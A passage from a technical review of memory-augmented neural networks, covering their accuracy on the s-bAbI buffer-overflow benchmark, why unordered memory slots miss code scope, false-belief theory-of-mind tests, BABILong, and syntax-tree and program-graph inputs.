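In total, the networks got 95.8% of the tautological writes right and 85.5% of the conditional ones. Conditional writes make up half of the test but more than three quarters of the errors. Two thirds of the conditional writes are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" would score 66.9% on them, about 19 points less than the networks scored.

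The most common mistake was missing an unsafe conditional write. In such a program, the index can usually take either a harmless value or an unsafe one, and a network that looks up only the harmless value will answer "safe". Memory networks are prone to this because their slots do not record which branch a line belongs to.

The median network never confused a conditional write with a tautological one. Sestili and colleagues believe that it checks whether the index variable appears in the condition of an `if` statement or loop, which is always the case for conditional writes and never for tautological ones. This check requires matching variable names but not working out which branch runs.

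### Was the training data exhaustive?

Sestili and colleagues write that the memory network seems to need "a nearly exhaustive amount of training data". A rough calculation supports this for tautological writes. Only the index and the length matter for these writes, and each takes one of 100 values, so there are 10,000 possible pairs. The largest training set has 307,650 labelled writes in 153,600 programs. If each training program has one conditional write, as each test program does, about 154,000 of the training writes are tautological, or about 15 for each pair.

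This assumes that the generator draws each index and length independently, with every value equally likely. The test data fit that assumption. The index is below the length in 4,950 of the 10,000 possible pairs, so 18,883 of the 38,148 tautological test writes should be safe, and 18,898 are. The paper defines a write as safe if the index is less than or equal to the length, which is off by one. That rule would make about 19,265 of the writes safe, so the labels apparently follow the correct rule, which requires the index to be below the length. With uniform draws, the chance that a given pair is missing from the largest training set is about one in five million, but about 38% of the pairs are missing from the smallest set, which has roughly 9,600 tautological writes.

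A table with 10,000 entries could therefore answer every tautological question correctly. The networks got 4.2% of them wrong, so they did not learn such a table exactly. They also had to learn that variable names are interchangeable. Ten names allow 90 combinations of one array and one index variable, which gives 90 × 10,000 = 900,000 combinations of names and numbers. The training set can contain at most 17% of these.

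The training data cannot cover conditional writes exhaustively. When an `if` with an unknown condition chooses between two index values, the answer depends on those two values and the length, which makes 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations. The 153,600 conditional writes in the training data can cover at most 15% of them. If the condition compares two known numbers, the answer depends on five numbers, which makes 100⁵ = 10 billion combinations, and the training data cover at most 0.0015%.

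The share of unsafe conditional writes, 66.9%, is consistent with this, since 67.2% would be unsafe if a write were safe only when two independent values both fell below the length. Both values must be below the length when a branch chooses between them and the condition is unknown. The same is true of a `while` loop that counts an index up to a limit, because the index ends at whichever is larger, its starting value or the limit. Sestili and colleagues do not say how the generator mixes these patterns, so the match could be partly luck.

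The networks got 85.5% of conditional writes right, so they must have generalized to combinations of numbers they had never seen. But this adds little to their F1 score. A table that stored every tautological answer and labeled every conditional write unsafe would reach an F1 of 87.6, only four points below the median network.

### Replacing every number with 0

Sestili and colleagues also asked what happens when a program contains numbers that weren't in the training data. They imagined adding 1,000 to every number in the test programs. An index of 30 and a length of 24 become 1,030 and 1,024, and the labels remain correct because every comparison has the same result. But the network has no embedding for 1,030, so the number has to be replaced with a token that has one. Someone who didn't know how the numbers had changed would have no basis for choosing that token, so the researchers replaced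 every number with 0.

The networks then got 49.9% of the tautological writes right, no better than guessing. On conditional writes they scored 66.6%, slightly below the 66.9% they would have got by always answering "unsafe". They could still tell conditional from tautological writes almost perfectly, a distinction that does not depend on numbers.

Any solver would have failed this test, because setting every index and length to 0 removes the information that separates safe writes from unsafe ones. Frama-C or a human expert would do no better at recovering the original labels. If the altered code is read literally, every tautological write is out of bounds, because it goes to cell 0 of an array with no cells, yet the networks called 89% of these writes safe. The experiment shows that the networks relied on the numbers, but not whether they compared quantities or memorised pairs of tokens.

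Leaving some pairs out of the training data would test this better. For example, training could omit every write with an index and length both between 40 and 49. Each number would still appear in other programs, so the network would have an embedding for it, but it would have to compare the two numbers rather than recall the answer. Sestili and colleagues recommend a network that reads numbers as quantities. Adding 1,000 is a fair test for such a network because it can take in 1,030 without a new token.

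The zeros do help show whether the networks could exploit the layout of a program. Kaushik and Lipton ran a similar check on bAbI by training a network on stories without the matching questions. The layout didn't help with tautological writes, where the networks called 89.2% of the safe writes and 88.7% of the unsafe writes safe. It helped a little with conditional writes, where they called 88.0% of the unsafe writes but only 76.7% of the safe writes unsafe, so something other than the numbers is related to the answer. This is likely the mixture of loops and conditions, since some patterns probably produce unsafe writes more often than others. Retraining a network on programs without numbers would show how much it can learn from the layout.

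### Outside the generator

Sestili and colleagues did not expect their networks to work on any code from outside the generator. They also tried to train on Juliet's buffer overflow programs, but every run failed. After a few passes through the data, the network gave the same answer, "safe" or "unsafe", for everything. This part of Juliet has 5,906 files and 4,096 overflowing lines in 116 variants, or about 35 overflowing lines per variant. The static analysers also did poorly on it, with F1 scores of 40.6 for the commercial tool, 16.3 for Frama-C, 8.0 for Clang and 2.2 for Cppcheck.

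Other classifiers had the same trouble with real programs. *Buffer Overflow Detection for C Programs is Hard to Learn* (2018), from a group that had worked on the static analyser Parfait, describes models that classified whole functions. The models did well on the labelled data, but much worse when the researchers ran them on real, unlabelled programs and checked the warnings by hand.

Later networks did better on s-bAbI. *Learning to map source code to software vulnerability using code-as-a-graph* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues at IBM, 2020) describes a graph neural network that takes a program's structure as input, including links that show which lines control which and where each value goes. Trained and tested on about 475,000 s-bAbI functions, it reached an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the memory network. The two scores measure slightly different things, because the IBM network judged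 whole functions and the memory network judged single writes. The graph network also scored 0.87 on Juliet, using 200,000 functions with many types of flaw, but only 0.5 on a large collection that includes real code.

A score of 0.99 on s-bAbI does not mean that a network has learned what an overflow is. The same group tested this in a second paper, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*. They took each unsafe program that a network had correctly flagged and deleted pieces of it, keeping only versions that still compiled and that the network still called unsafe. When nothing more could go, they checked with a static analyser whether the overflow was still there. If it had disappeared, the network's answer did not depend on it. Their "signal-aware recall" counts a flagged program only if the overflow survives the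 deletions:

| Network, on s-bAbI | F1 | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 97.4 | 95.4 | 58.4 |
| Recurrent network | 97.5 | 95.9 | 59.6 |
| Graph network | 99.6 | 99.7 | 62.7 |

The networks therefore still gave a warning for more than a third of the unsafe programs they had flagged, even after the flaw was gone. The three networks also flagged nearly the same programs, although their designs have little in common, and Suneja and colleagues take this as a sign that all three learned the same quirks of the generated data. However, the shortened programs look unlike anything in the training data, and a network might answer oddly for that reason alone. A simpler example from the same paper avoids some of that problem. A graph network with an F1 of 99 correctly flagged a write to cell 93 of a 55-cell array. When the researchers added the line `a = 43;` after the write,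 where it cannot affect anything, the network used the wrong number and changed its answer to "safe".

On 6,728 functions from real projects such as OpenSSL, the group's three networks reached accuracies between 57% and 60%. The group did not test a memory network in this way, so nobody knows how close it would come to its score of 91.7.

Experiments of this size are weak evidence of what AI can do with C code today. In 2026, general-purpose language models find security flaws in large, widely used programs. Working as agents, they can read the source, write an input that should trigger a suspected overflow, and run the program to check. Running the program executes its branches and arithmetic exactly, whereas a memory network has to get the same result from a few weighted averages of line vectors.

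## Scope: what a list of independent lines leaves out

The memory networks made most of their mistakes on s-bAbI's conditional writes, partly because a slot does not record the scope of its line.

Programmers mostly use the word "scope" for names. *Code2Bench* (2025), for instance, treats scopes as nested regions of code (modules, functions, blocks) in which a program defines names and looks them up. The broader sense, the part of a text or program within which a statement holds, also covers conditions. Scope is easy to confuse with recency, binding and control flow:

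| | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | Which statement came last? | After `x = 31;` and then `x = 48;`, x is 48. |
| Binding | Which value belongs to which name? | `x = 5;` and `y = 50;` give 5 to x and 50 to y. |
| Control flow | Which lines run, and in what order? | If c is 0, the program skips the body of `if (c) { x = 5; }`. |
| Scope | Which lines does a condition govern? | The braces put `x = 5;` under `if (c)`, whatever c is. |

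A memory network has some means of handling recency and binding. Time encoding marks how far back a line is, and a name and its value usually share a line and therefore a slot. Scope depends only on the text, so a reader can work it out from the braces without knowing c, but the braces are on other lines and so in other slots.

### Two programs with the same lines

The two programs below differ only in the order of lines 5 and 6.

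| Line | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `char buf[20];` | `char buf[20];` |
| 2 | `int c = rand();` | `int c = rand();` |
| 3 | `int x = 50;` | `int x = 50;` |
| 4 | `if (c) {` | `if (c) {` |
| 5 | `x = 5;` | `}` |
| 6 | `}` | `x = 5;` |
| 7 | `buf[x] = 'a';` | `buf[x] = 'a';` |

C treats 0 as false. If c is 0 in program A, x stays 50 and line 7 writes far past the end of a 20-cell array. In program B the block is empty, so x is always 5 and the write is safe. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) gives the general principle that the paths through a program determine which assignments can reach a later use of a variable. Both 50 and 5 can reach line 7 in A, but only 5 can in B. A write is safe only if every value that can reach it keeps it within the array.

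Now suppose a memory network has no information about the order of the lines. Its answer follows from three premises:

1. A slot depends only on the tokens of its own line, so `x = 5;` produces the same vectors in A and in B. Indentation might have given the block away, but the tokeniser that Sestili and colleagues used discards it.
2. The question is the line `buf[x] = 'a';` in both programs, so the state starts out the same.
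3. A read adds up the slots' contents, each multiplied by its attention weight, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

The first read therefore returns the same vector for both programs, so the state after the first hop and every later read are also the same. The network gives A and B the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. It would get exactly half right on a test made up of such pairs.

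More training data, more hops or longer vectors would not help, because the argument holds whatever numbers are in the embedding matrices. Gates and nonlinearities between hops would not help either, because they act only on the state and on what the read returns. The argument applies fully to Choi and colleagues' network, which has no line numbers.

### What line numbers change

Sestili's networks do have line numbers, which breaks the first premise. Write v for the vector that the words of `x = 5;` add up to, w for the vector of `}`, and n₅ and n₆ for the vectors of the two line numbers. The slots for lines 5 and 6 are then

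A: v + n₅ and w + n₆

B: w + n₅ and v + n₆

The other five slots are identical, and the two that differ add up to v + w + n₅ + n₆ in both programs. A read therefore returns different vectors for A and B only if the network gives those two slots different weights.

A line's number alone does not determine whether the line is inside a block. Adding an unrelated declaration at the top of program A moves `x = 5;` to line 6, its position in program B, but A is still unsafe. The assignment is inside the block only if its line number falls between those of `if (c) {` and `}`, and these three numbers are in three different slots.

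Once the memories differ, the argument doesn't rule out that a network with enough hops and enough data could learn to make this comparison. For program A, the network would have to start from `buf[x]` and find the array's length and the latest assignment to x. It would then need that assignment's line number to look for the braces around it. After finding that the assignment is inside a block the program may skip, it would have to go back for the earlier assignment, `x = 50;`, and compare both values with 20. If each read waits for the result of the one before, this takes at least three reads, which uses up all three hops even without a loop.

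One read can collect several lines at once, but it returns only their weighted sum. If it gives the assignment and the brace equal weights, it adds their words and line numbers together, so the result doesn't show which number belongs to which line.

The number of layouts also grows quickly. In a program of 20 lines, one `if` line, one closing brace and one assignment can be arranged in 3,420 ways, since the assignment can come before, inside or after the block. With three blocks that may nest, there are 2,713,200 ways to place the braces and the assignment. Sestili's largest training set has 153,600 programs, enough to cover at most about one in 18 of these. Programs from a generator are more regular than this. Unlike a network that memorises layouts, one that had learned to compare line numbers in general wouldn't need to see every layout. Testing on pairs like A and B, and counting a pair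 only when both answers are right, would distinguish the two.

### The sample program from the s-bAbI paper

Sestili and colleagues print one program from their generator to show why control flow matters. It has 24 lines. With shorter variable names, and leaving out everything that doesn't affect the conditional write, it comes down to this:

1. `char a[11];`
2. `int limit = rand();`
3. `int i = 42;`
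4. `if (limit < 9) {`
5. `} else {`
6. `limit = 69;`
7. `}`
8. `while (i < limit) {`
9. `i++;`
10. `}`
11. `a[i] = 's';`

In their explanation, `limit` can be any number, so the program sometimes takes the `else` branch, which sets `limit` to 69. The loop then raises `i` from 42 to 69, and line 11 writes outside the 11-cell array. They expected this write to be harder for an AI system than the program's other write, which puts a character in cell 75 of a 50-cell array.

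Their reasoning is correct, but the answer does not require it. `i` starts at 42, which is already outside the array, and only goes up, so it is out of bounds even if `limit` is below 9 and the loop never runs. Lines 1 and 3 are enough to answer the question, and a network that has never learned what `else` means can get it right with the same two lookups and one comparison that a tautological write needs.

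The branch matters once the array has 50 cells. Changing the 69 as well makes the position of line 6 matter:

| Version | `limit` starts below 9 | `limit` starts at 9 or more | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cells, as printed | writes to cell 42, outside | writes to cell 69, outside | unsafe |
| 50 cells | writes to cell 42, inside | writes to cell 69, outside | unsafe |
| 50 cells, line 6 sets 45 | writes to cell 42, inside | writes to cell 45, inside | safe |
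| The same, with lines 5 and 6 swapped | writes to cell 45, inside | may write to any cell from 42 up | unsafe |

In the second version, a network that looks up only the starting value will wrongly answer "safe". Like programs A and B, the last two versions contain the same lines. Their label depends on which side of `} else {` the assignment falls.

The networks' score of 85.5% on conditional writes is weak evidence that they follow branches. Suppose each conditional write has two possible index values, drawn independently from 0 to 99 like the array length, which fits the share of unsafe writes in the test. A rule that compares only one of the two values with the length would then be right 83.3% of the time, recognising every safe write and catching about three quarters of the unsafe ones. The networks did not learn exactly this rule, since they also raise false alarms, but they score only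 two points higher.

### Scope in ordinary language

Two of the bAbI tasks that Weston and colleagues designed involve something like scope. One tests negation with sentences such as "Fred is no longer in the office". The other tests indefinite knowledge. After reading "John is either in the classroom or the playground", a model should answer "maybe" to "Is John in the classroom?" With 1,000 training questions, Sukhbaatar and colleagues' MemN2N got 13.2% of the negation questions and 15.1% of the indefinite knowledge questions wrong. With 10,000, its error rates fell to 0.8% and 2.4%.

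These good results provide little evidence about how memory networks handle scope across lines, because no statement in these two tasks governs the sentences after it. "No longer" and "either" appear in the same sentence as the words they govern, so one memory slot holds both and the embeddings can learn what the combination means.

Ordinary stories often have scope too. In "Sandra began to tell a made-up story. John went to the garden. Sandra finished her story," the second sentence does not imply that John is in the garden. It would if it came last. The first and last sentences work like braces, so a network that stores the three sentences separately has the same difficulty as with the two C programs.

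### Who believes what

Beliefs have scope too, because an event affects a person's beliefs only if they learn of it. Psychologists test whether children understand this with a story in which Sally leaves her marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for the marble, most three-year-olds name the box, where it is, while most older children name the basket. The ability to reason about what others know and want is called theory of mind.

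The order of events matters here just as it does in the programs. If Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry and Sally then leaves, Sally will look in the pantry. If the same two sentences are reversed, so that Sally leaves first, she will look in the fridge.

*How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths, 2017) tested MemN2N on stories of this kind. Some stories stated beliefs outright ("Sally believes the milk is in the pantry"), while in others the network had to infer them from actions. None of the test stories stated beliefs, and in half of them Sally had missed the move. Even when the training stories had the same form as the test stories, the median accuracy over many runs was only about 55%.

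In one of the failures, a network trained on stories that stated Sally's belief before she acted passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief test. Grant and colleagues suggest that it had learned to find the sentence that mentions both Sally and a container. In a test story that sentence is "Sally placed the milk in the pantry", which gives the right answer if she did not see the milk being moved and the wrong one if she did.

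The researchers then gave the network a separate memory for each character, holding only the sentences that character had witnessed. Accuracy rose under every training condition and came close to 100% with the most varied training stories. However, the researchers told the network who had witnessed what in each story, during both training and testing, so it used scope without having to work it out.

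Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, made the test stricter. They asked four questions about each kind of story: where the milk was at the beginning, where it is now, where Sally will look for it (a first-order belief), and where Anne thinks Sally will look (a second-order belief). Anyone who enters a room sees where everything is. An easy version has one episode per story. In the full version, test stories contain four episodes and end with a single question.

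All the networks in the test scored 100% on the easy version, though for MemN2N this was the best of ten runs, and its median run got only about half the first-order questions right on the two kinds of false-belief story. These are the overall accuracies, with and without irrelevant sentences that the researchers inserted at random into the test stories:

| Network | Easy | Easy, with extra sentences | Full | Full, with extra sentences |
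|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemN2N | 100% | 90.3% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| Separate memory per character | 100% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Recurrent Entity Network | 100% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% |
| Relation Network | 100% | 87.8% | 94.3% | 76.8% |

The Relation Network, which examines sentences in pairs, does best on the full version and loses the most accuracy when irrelevant sentences are added. None of the four models passed the full version; Nematzadeh and colleagues required more than 95% on every question type.

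MemN2N did worst on Sally's own belief. Every episode begins with Anne and Sally entering the kitchen, where the milk is in the fridge:

| Story | What happens next | Where Sally will look | MemN2N's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Anne moves the milk to the pantry. | pantry | 78.2% |
| False belief | Sally leaves. Anne moves the milk to the pantry. | fridge | 17.3% |
| Second-order false belief | Sally leaves. Anne moves the milk to the pantry and leaves. Sally comes back. | pantry | 56.4% |

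Always naming the milk's real location would be right for two of the three kinds of story, or 67% of the time if they are equally common. MemN2N averages 51%. It scores 17.3% on false beliefs (the paper's text gives 5.1%), far below what random guessing between fridge and pantry would score.

People find second-order questions harder than first-order ones, and children can answer them only from around age six or seven, but MemN2N did worse on first-order questions. Nematzadeh and colleagues suspected that it had trouble giving different answers to the same question in two similar kinds of story. They tested this by mislabelling the data so that the first-order answer was the same in both kinds of false-belief story, and median accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The network could learn to separate two groups of stories but not all three.

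Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) examined the attention of a memory network on these stories in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*. They explain its successes and failures by whether it can classify each story by type. The construction of the data makes this plausible. In a single episode, somebody leaves only if the story involves a false belief, and Anne leaves only if the belief is second-order. A network could therefore identify the type of story from its sentences, ignoring their order, and give the answer that goes with that type. With four episodes in memory, the exits from different episodes mix, and the network has to work out which exit goes with which move.

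The effect of memory size supports this reading. When the researchers cut the memory from 50 slots to 10, enough for at most two episodes, MemN2N's accuracy on the first-order question about false-belief stories rose to 97.5%. The smaller memory dropped most of the other episodes.

Nickel, Le and Boureau (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, similarly found that biases in the existing test data let a model answer without any theory of mind. They built a new set of questions, now known as ToMi, that controls for these biases. Methods that had succeeded on the older tests failed on it.

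Large language models now do much of this easily. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a second-order test in which the text mentions both possible answers in random order, so that neither copying nor choosing the latest mention works. Instruction-tuned models pass it once they reach about 7 billion parameters, and frontier models make no errors.

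*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the stored vector for each drink also contains markers for the character and the container it goes with, in effect "first character, first container". The model uses these markers to find the right drink when asked. If the text mentions that one character can see the other, the model uses a further marker to add what the observer saw. To check this, the researchers replaced the vector at the end of the question with one from a different story, in which the answer was the first drink mentioned. The model then answered with the first drink in its own story rather than the other story's drink, so the vector must have contained a pointer to a position rather than the word itself. A MemN2N slot cannot hold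 such markers because other sentences never change it.

The same mechanism may also work for code. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track when a representation, such as a character's belief, no longer matches the current state of the world. The heads behaved the same way on tasks about outdated photographs and on aliasing tasks without natural language, where two names can refer to one stored object.

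Smaller models still have trouble with ToMi. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, most of them small or cheap, 254 ToMi questions with two possible answers each. The models scored between 47% and 72%.

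## Architectures that keep track of state and scope

A MemN2N slot holds one sentence, and other sentences don't change its contents. Two families of networks remove this restriction. The first rewrites its memory while reading, so a slot can hold the milk's current location and the memory doesn't need to keep every line that mentions it. The second takes a program's structure as part of its input, including which lines sit inside which block. Researchers have tested the first family mostly on state, meaning what is true at the end of a story, and have usually given the second family precomputed scope information.

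### The Recurrent Entity Network

MemN2N does all its interpretation after the question arrives, whereas the Recurrent Entity Network does most of it while reading. Mikael Henaff, Jason Weston and colleagues presented this design in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*. The network has a fixed number of slots, typically 5 to 20, and ideally each slot follows one person, object or place.

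Slot j holds two vectors. The key w_j says which entity the slot follows, and it stays fixed after training. The content h_j records what the network currently knows about that entity. For each new sentence, with vector s, the network updates every slot in four steps:

g_j = σ(s · h_j + s · w_j)

ĥ_j = φ(U h_j + V w_j + W s)

h_j ← h_j + g_j ĥ_j

h_j ← h_j / |h_j|

The first line computes a gate between 0 and 1, which opens if the sentence matches the slot's key or its current content. The second line proposes new content, using three learned matrices that all slots share and a function φ, which can be a simple nonlinearity or the identity. The third adds this new content to the slot, scaled by the gate, and the fourth rescales the slot's content to length 1.

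A score of 0 gives a gate of 0.5, so a sentence with that score still updates the slot. The network has to learn vectors that give irrelevant sentences a clearly negative score. A score of −4, for example, gives a gate of only 0.018.

The rescaling makes the network forget. Suppose the first number in Mary's slot stands for the kitchen and the second for the garden, and the slot holds (1, 0). When the network reads a sentence about the garden with the gate fully open, it adds (0, 2). The sum is (1, 2), and dividing by its length gives (0.45, 0.89). The kitchen value has fallen from 1 to 0.45 although nothing was subtracted from it, and the next move will shrink it again.

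Henaff and colleagues explain the design with two sentences, "Mary picked up the ball" and "Mary went to the garden". The first sentence matches the keys of both the Mary slot and the ball slot, so both gates open. Mary's slot now records that she has the ball, and the ball's slot records that Mary has it. The second sentence does not mention the ball, but the ball slot's content now includes Mary, so s · h_j is high and its gate opens too. The network can then write "garden" into both slots. Answering "Where is the ball?" now takes a single lookup, whereas MemN2N needs one read to find Mary and another to find the garden. The network answers with one MemN2N-style read over the slots, followed by a nonlinearity.

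A well-trained network should behave this way, and in one experiment a network came close. Henaff and colleagues fixed each key to the embedding of a particular word, trained the network on two-fact questions and looked up which word each slot's content most resembled at the end of a story. In the story, John carries the football to the hallway, puts it down and then walks to the kitchen. The football's slot was closest to "hallway" and John's to "kitchen", so the network had stopped updating the football's location once John put it down. The contents of the room slots were mostly useless, probably because no training question was about who was in a room.

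### Two agents on a grid

To test state directly, Henaff and colleagues wrote stories about two agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Each line places an agent, turns it to face a direction or moves it forward by one to five squares, and the network must predict where each agent ends up. In their sample story, agent 2 starts at (9,7) facing north, moves 2, turns east, moves 1, turns south and moves 5, which leaves it at (10,4). Nearly every line about an agent can affect the answer, and the effect of a move depends on the agent's latest turn.

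These are the errors for stories of 10, 20 and 40 lines, for the best of five runs:

| Lines in the story | MemN2N | LSTM | Recurrent Entity Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 63% | 16% | 0% |
| 40 | 90% | 23% | 0% |

MemN2N used two fewer hops than the story had lines, up to 38 for the longest stories. This was enough to visit every relevant line, but each read had to find the right one and add its effect to a single state. Training may also have failed, since gradients have to pass back through as many as 38 softmax steps. The table therefore does not prove that a fixed list of lines cannot solve the task. The LSTM, which also rewrites its state as it reads, did much better than MemN2N.

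The Entity Network also handled longer stories than those it had trained on. After training on stories of up to 20 lines, it had an error rate of 0% at 40 lines, 1% at 50 and 8% at 80.

The grid task tests state and recency, but hardly scope. An agent keeps its direction until it turns again, so only the latest statement about its direction matters. Nothing in the task works like the closing brace of a conditional block, after which a reader has to keep both possible values of `x` because `x = 5;` may or may not have run.

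The argument about two programs with the same lines does not apply to the Entity Network, because it reads in order and its slot for x can end up different when `x = 5;` comes before the brace instead of after it. The network would still have to learn to update that slot when it reads `if (c) {`, a line that doesn't mention x. Slots cannot use each other's contents, so the slot for x could not draw on another slot that tracked the open blocks. Henaff and colleagues did not test the network on code. The nearest thing to a test of scope is the false-belief stories of Nematzadeh and colleagues, on which the Entity Network did better than MemN2N but still failed.

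### Other rewritable memories on bAbI

On bAbI, with 10,000 training questions per task, the Entity Network had an average error of 0.5% and was the first network to pass all 20 tasks. That average comes from training a separate network on each task and keeping the best of ten runs on held-out questions. A single network trained on all the tasks had an average error of 9.7% over five runs. With 1,000 questions per task, separate networks had an average error of 29.6%, about twice MemN2N's 13.9%, and got 56.4% of two-fact questions wrong, compared with 8.3% for MemN2N. Learning to update a memory apparently takes more examples than learning to search one.

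Part of the gain also comes from the sentence encoder, which multiplies each word's vector by a learned mask for its position before summing the vectors. Without the mask, the Entity Network got 74.0% of path-finding questions and 40.5% of positional questions wrong, almost the same error rates as a MemN2N that also ignored word order.

The Differentiable Neural Computer, which Graves and others published in 2016, keeps the Neural Turing Machine's controller and adds a record of which memory slots are free and the order in which it filled them. It can therefore reuse slots and read back a sequence in the order it was written. Its best run had an average bAbI error of 3.8% with two failed tasks, compared with 20.1% and 16 failed tasks for the Neural Turing Machine. Over 20 runs, however, its error averaged 16.7%, and a typical run failed 11 tasks.

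DMN+, an improved Dynamic Memory Network that Xiong, Merity and Socher also published in 2016, stores one vector per sentence, as MemN2N does, but first runs a recurrent network over the sentence vectors in both directions. Each stored vector then carries some information from the surrounding sentences, which a MemN2N slot lacks. In principle, this would let the slot for `x = 5;` record that a brace has opened above it. On the bAbI tasks, DMN+ had an average error of 2.8%, with no errors on path finding and 4.2% on positional reasoning, and it failed only basic induction. None of these tasks has nested blocks, so the scores don't show whether information from surrounding sentences would be enough for scope.

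Working Memory Networks change the end of the process and leave the stored sentences as they are. Pavez, Allende and Allende-Cid (2018), in *Working Memory Networks*, kept the result of each hop in a separate buffer, where MemN2N adds it to the state. With four hops the buffer holds four vectors o_1 to o_4. A small network g then looks at every pair together with the question u, and the results add up:

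r = Σ_i,j g(o_i, o_j, u)

Keeping the hop results separate addresses a weakness in MemN2N, which sums its reads into one state. If one hop returns a brace and another returns an assignment, g can still compare their positions. Comparing only the hop results also takes less computation than comparing all the stored sentences directly, as a Relation Network does. Four results make 16 pairs, while 30 sentences make 900, and Pavez and colleagues measured their version as almost 20 times faster at that size.

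The network's best run out of ten, trained on all the tasks together, had an average error of 0.4%. It failed only the three-fact questions, with an error of 5.3%. Its error on path-finding was 0.6%, compared with 75.7% for the standard MemN2N under joint training, and its error on positional reasoning was 0.3%, compared with 41.8%. Since the network never changes its stored sentences, these results suggest that the two tasks needed a better way to combine facts rather than a memory that tracks state.

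| Network | Training | Error, selected run | Failed tasks | Error, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger MemN2N | one network per task | 4.2% | 3 | not reported |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | all tasks together | 3.8% | 2 | 16.7% |
| DMN+ | one network per task | 2.8% | 1 | not reported |
| Recurrent Entity Network | one network per task | 0.5% | 0 | not reported |
| Recurrent Entity Network | all tasks together | 7.4% | 4 | 9.7% |
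| Working Memory Network | all tasks together | 0.4% | 1 | 1.7% |

The last column gives the fairest comparison and includes only the jointly trained networks. In that column, the Working Memory Network's typical run is better than the best runs of the other two networks.

### Recurrent memory in long texts

All these networks read short stories. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) scatters the sentences of the bAbI stories through the text of old books, so the two facts needed to answer a question might be hundreds of pages apart. Researchers can make the text as long as they like by adding more of the books.

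A recurrent-memory transformer processes texts this long in segments. In these experiments each segment had 512 tokens, and the model passed 16 memory vectors from one segment to the next, rewriting them each time. Its memory therefore stays the same size however long the text is. Kuratov and colleagues started from GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, and trained it separately on each task. They began with stories that fit into one segment and added longer ones until the text reached 32 segments, about 16,000 tokens.

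The trained models lost little accuracy up to 128,000 tokens and still worked at 11 million, more than 600 times the training length. A variant with an associative memory answered single-fact questions in texts of up to 50 million tokens. *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024), an earlier account of the benchmark, also describes a version that can look back at the memory vectors of earlier segments, which restores some of MemN2N's searching. *Diagonal Batching Unlocks Parallelism in Recurrent Memory Transformers for Long Contexts* (2025) added the associative memory to a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B.

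The general-purpose language models of 2024, which had no special training, did worse. They used only 10 to 20% of the text they could accept, and their accuracy dropped as the number of supporting facts rose. Even with no book text around the stories, the median model correctly answered 99% of one-fact, 64% of two-fact and 38% of three-fact questions. The comparison somewhat favors the small models, which had 10,000 training stories per task.

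Another common remedy for long texts is to search them for passages similar to the question. This reached about 60% accuracy on one-fact questions but did worse than guessing on questions that needed two or three facts. Like MemN2N with a single hop, such a search finds the line about the milk but not the later line about where the person carrying it went.

BABILong tests whether a model can keep track of state across long stretches of book text. It doesn't test scope, because the book text never changes what the sentences hidden in it mean. A book could change their meaning, for example with a dream that begins in chapter 2 and ends in chapter 9, but the benchmark uses the books only as noise.

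### Paths through a syntax tree

The second family starts from the program's structure. A parser turns source code into an abstract syntax tree, in which each construct is a node and the things inside it are its children. In program A from the previous section, where `x = 5;` is inside the `if`, the assignment is a child of the block, the block is a child of the `if`, and the `if` is a child of the function. In program B, where the assignment comes after the closing brace, it is a child of the function. The tree represents a pair of braces on separate lines as a single relation between nodes.

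Sestili and colleagues suggested this kind of input as the remedy for their memory network's trouble with scope, naming "a bag of AST paths" as one way to do it. The idea comes from Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*. Their program takes pairs of leaves in the tree, such as two variable names, and records the route between them. For the x in `x = 5;` and the x in `buf[x]`, the two routes are:

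- Program A: assignment, block, `if`, function body, assignment, array access.
- Program B: assignment, function body, assignment, array access.

Each item in the bag is a leaf, a route and another leaf. The network looks up an embedding for each of the three, joins them into one vector, scores the result and takes a weighted average over the bag. Program A's bag contains a route through an `if` and program B's doesn't, so the network can tell the two programs apart with a single read and without comparing line numbers.

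The bag has one embedding for each whole route, so a route through four nested blocks has no embedding if the training routes passed through at most three, just as the number 1,030 had none in the zeros experiment. The average also describes the whole piece of code, while a buffer-overflow checker has to classify one write out of several.

Alon and colleagues trained the network on 14 million Java methods to predict a method's name from its body, such as `reverseArray` for a loop that copies an array back to front. It scored an F1 of 58.4, against 49.9 for an earlier system that used the same kind of paths with a different learning method. Predicting a name well requires a rough idea of what the code is for, but seldom requires knowing which of two assignments reaches a given line, so the test is little evidence of how well the network tracks state or scope. Sestili and colleagues proposed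 using the paths for s-bAbI but did not try them there.

### Program graphs

Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, went further and gave the network the results of a program analysis as well as the tree. Their input is a graph whose nodes are the tokens and the nodes of the syntax tree, connected by ten kinds of link. Some links follow the tree or the order of the tokens, and others follow the data. For example, "last write" links connect each use of a variable to every place where the program could have last set it.

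The x in `buf[x]` has links to both `x = 5;` and `int x = 50;` in program A, but only to `x = 5;` in program B. The analysis has already determined which values can reach the write, so the network only has to read them.

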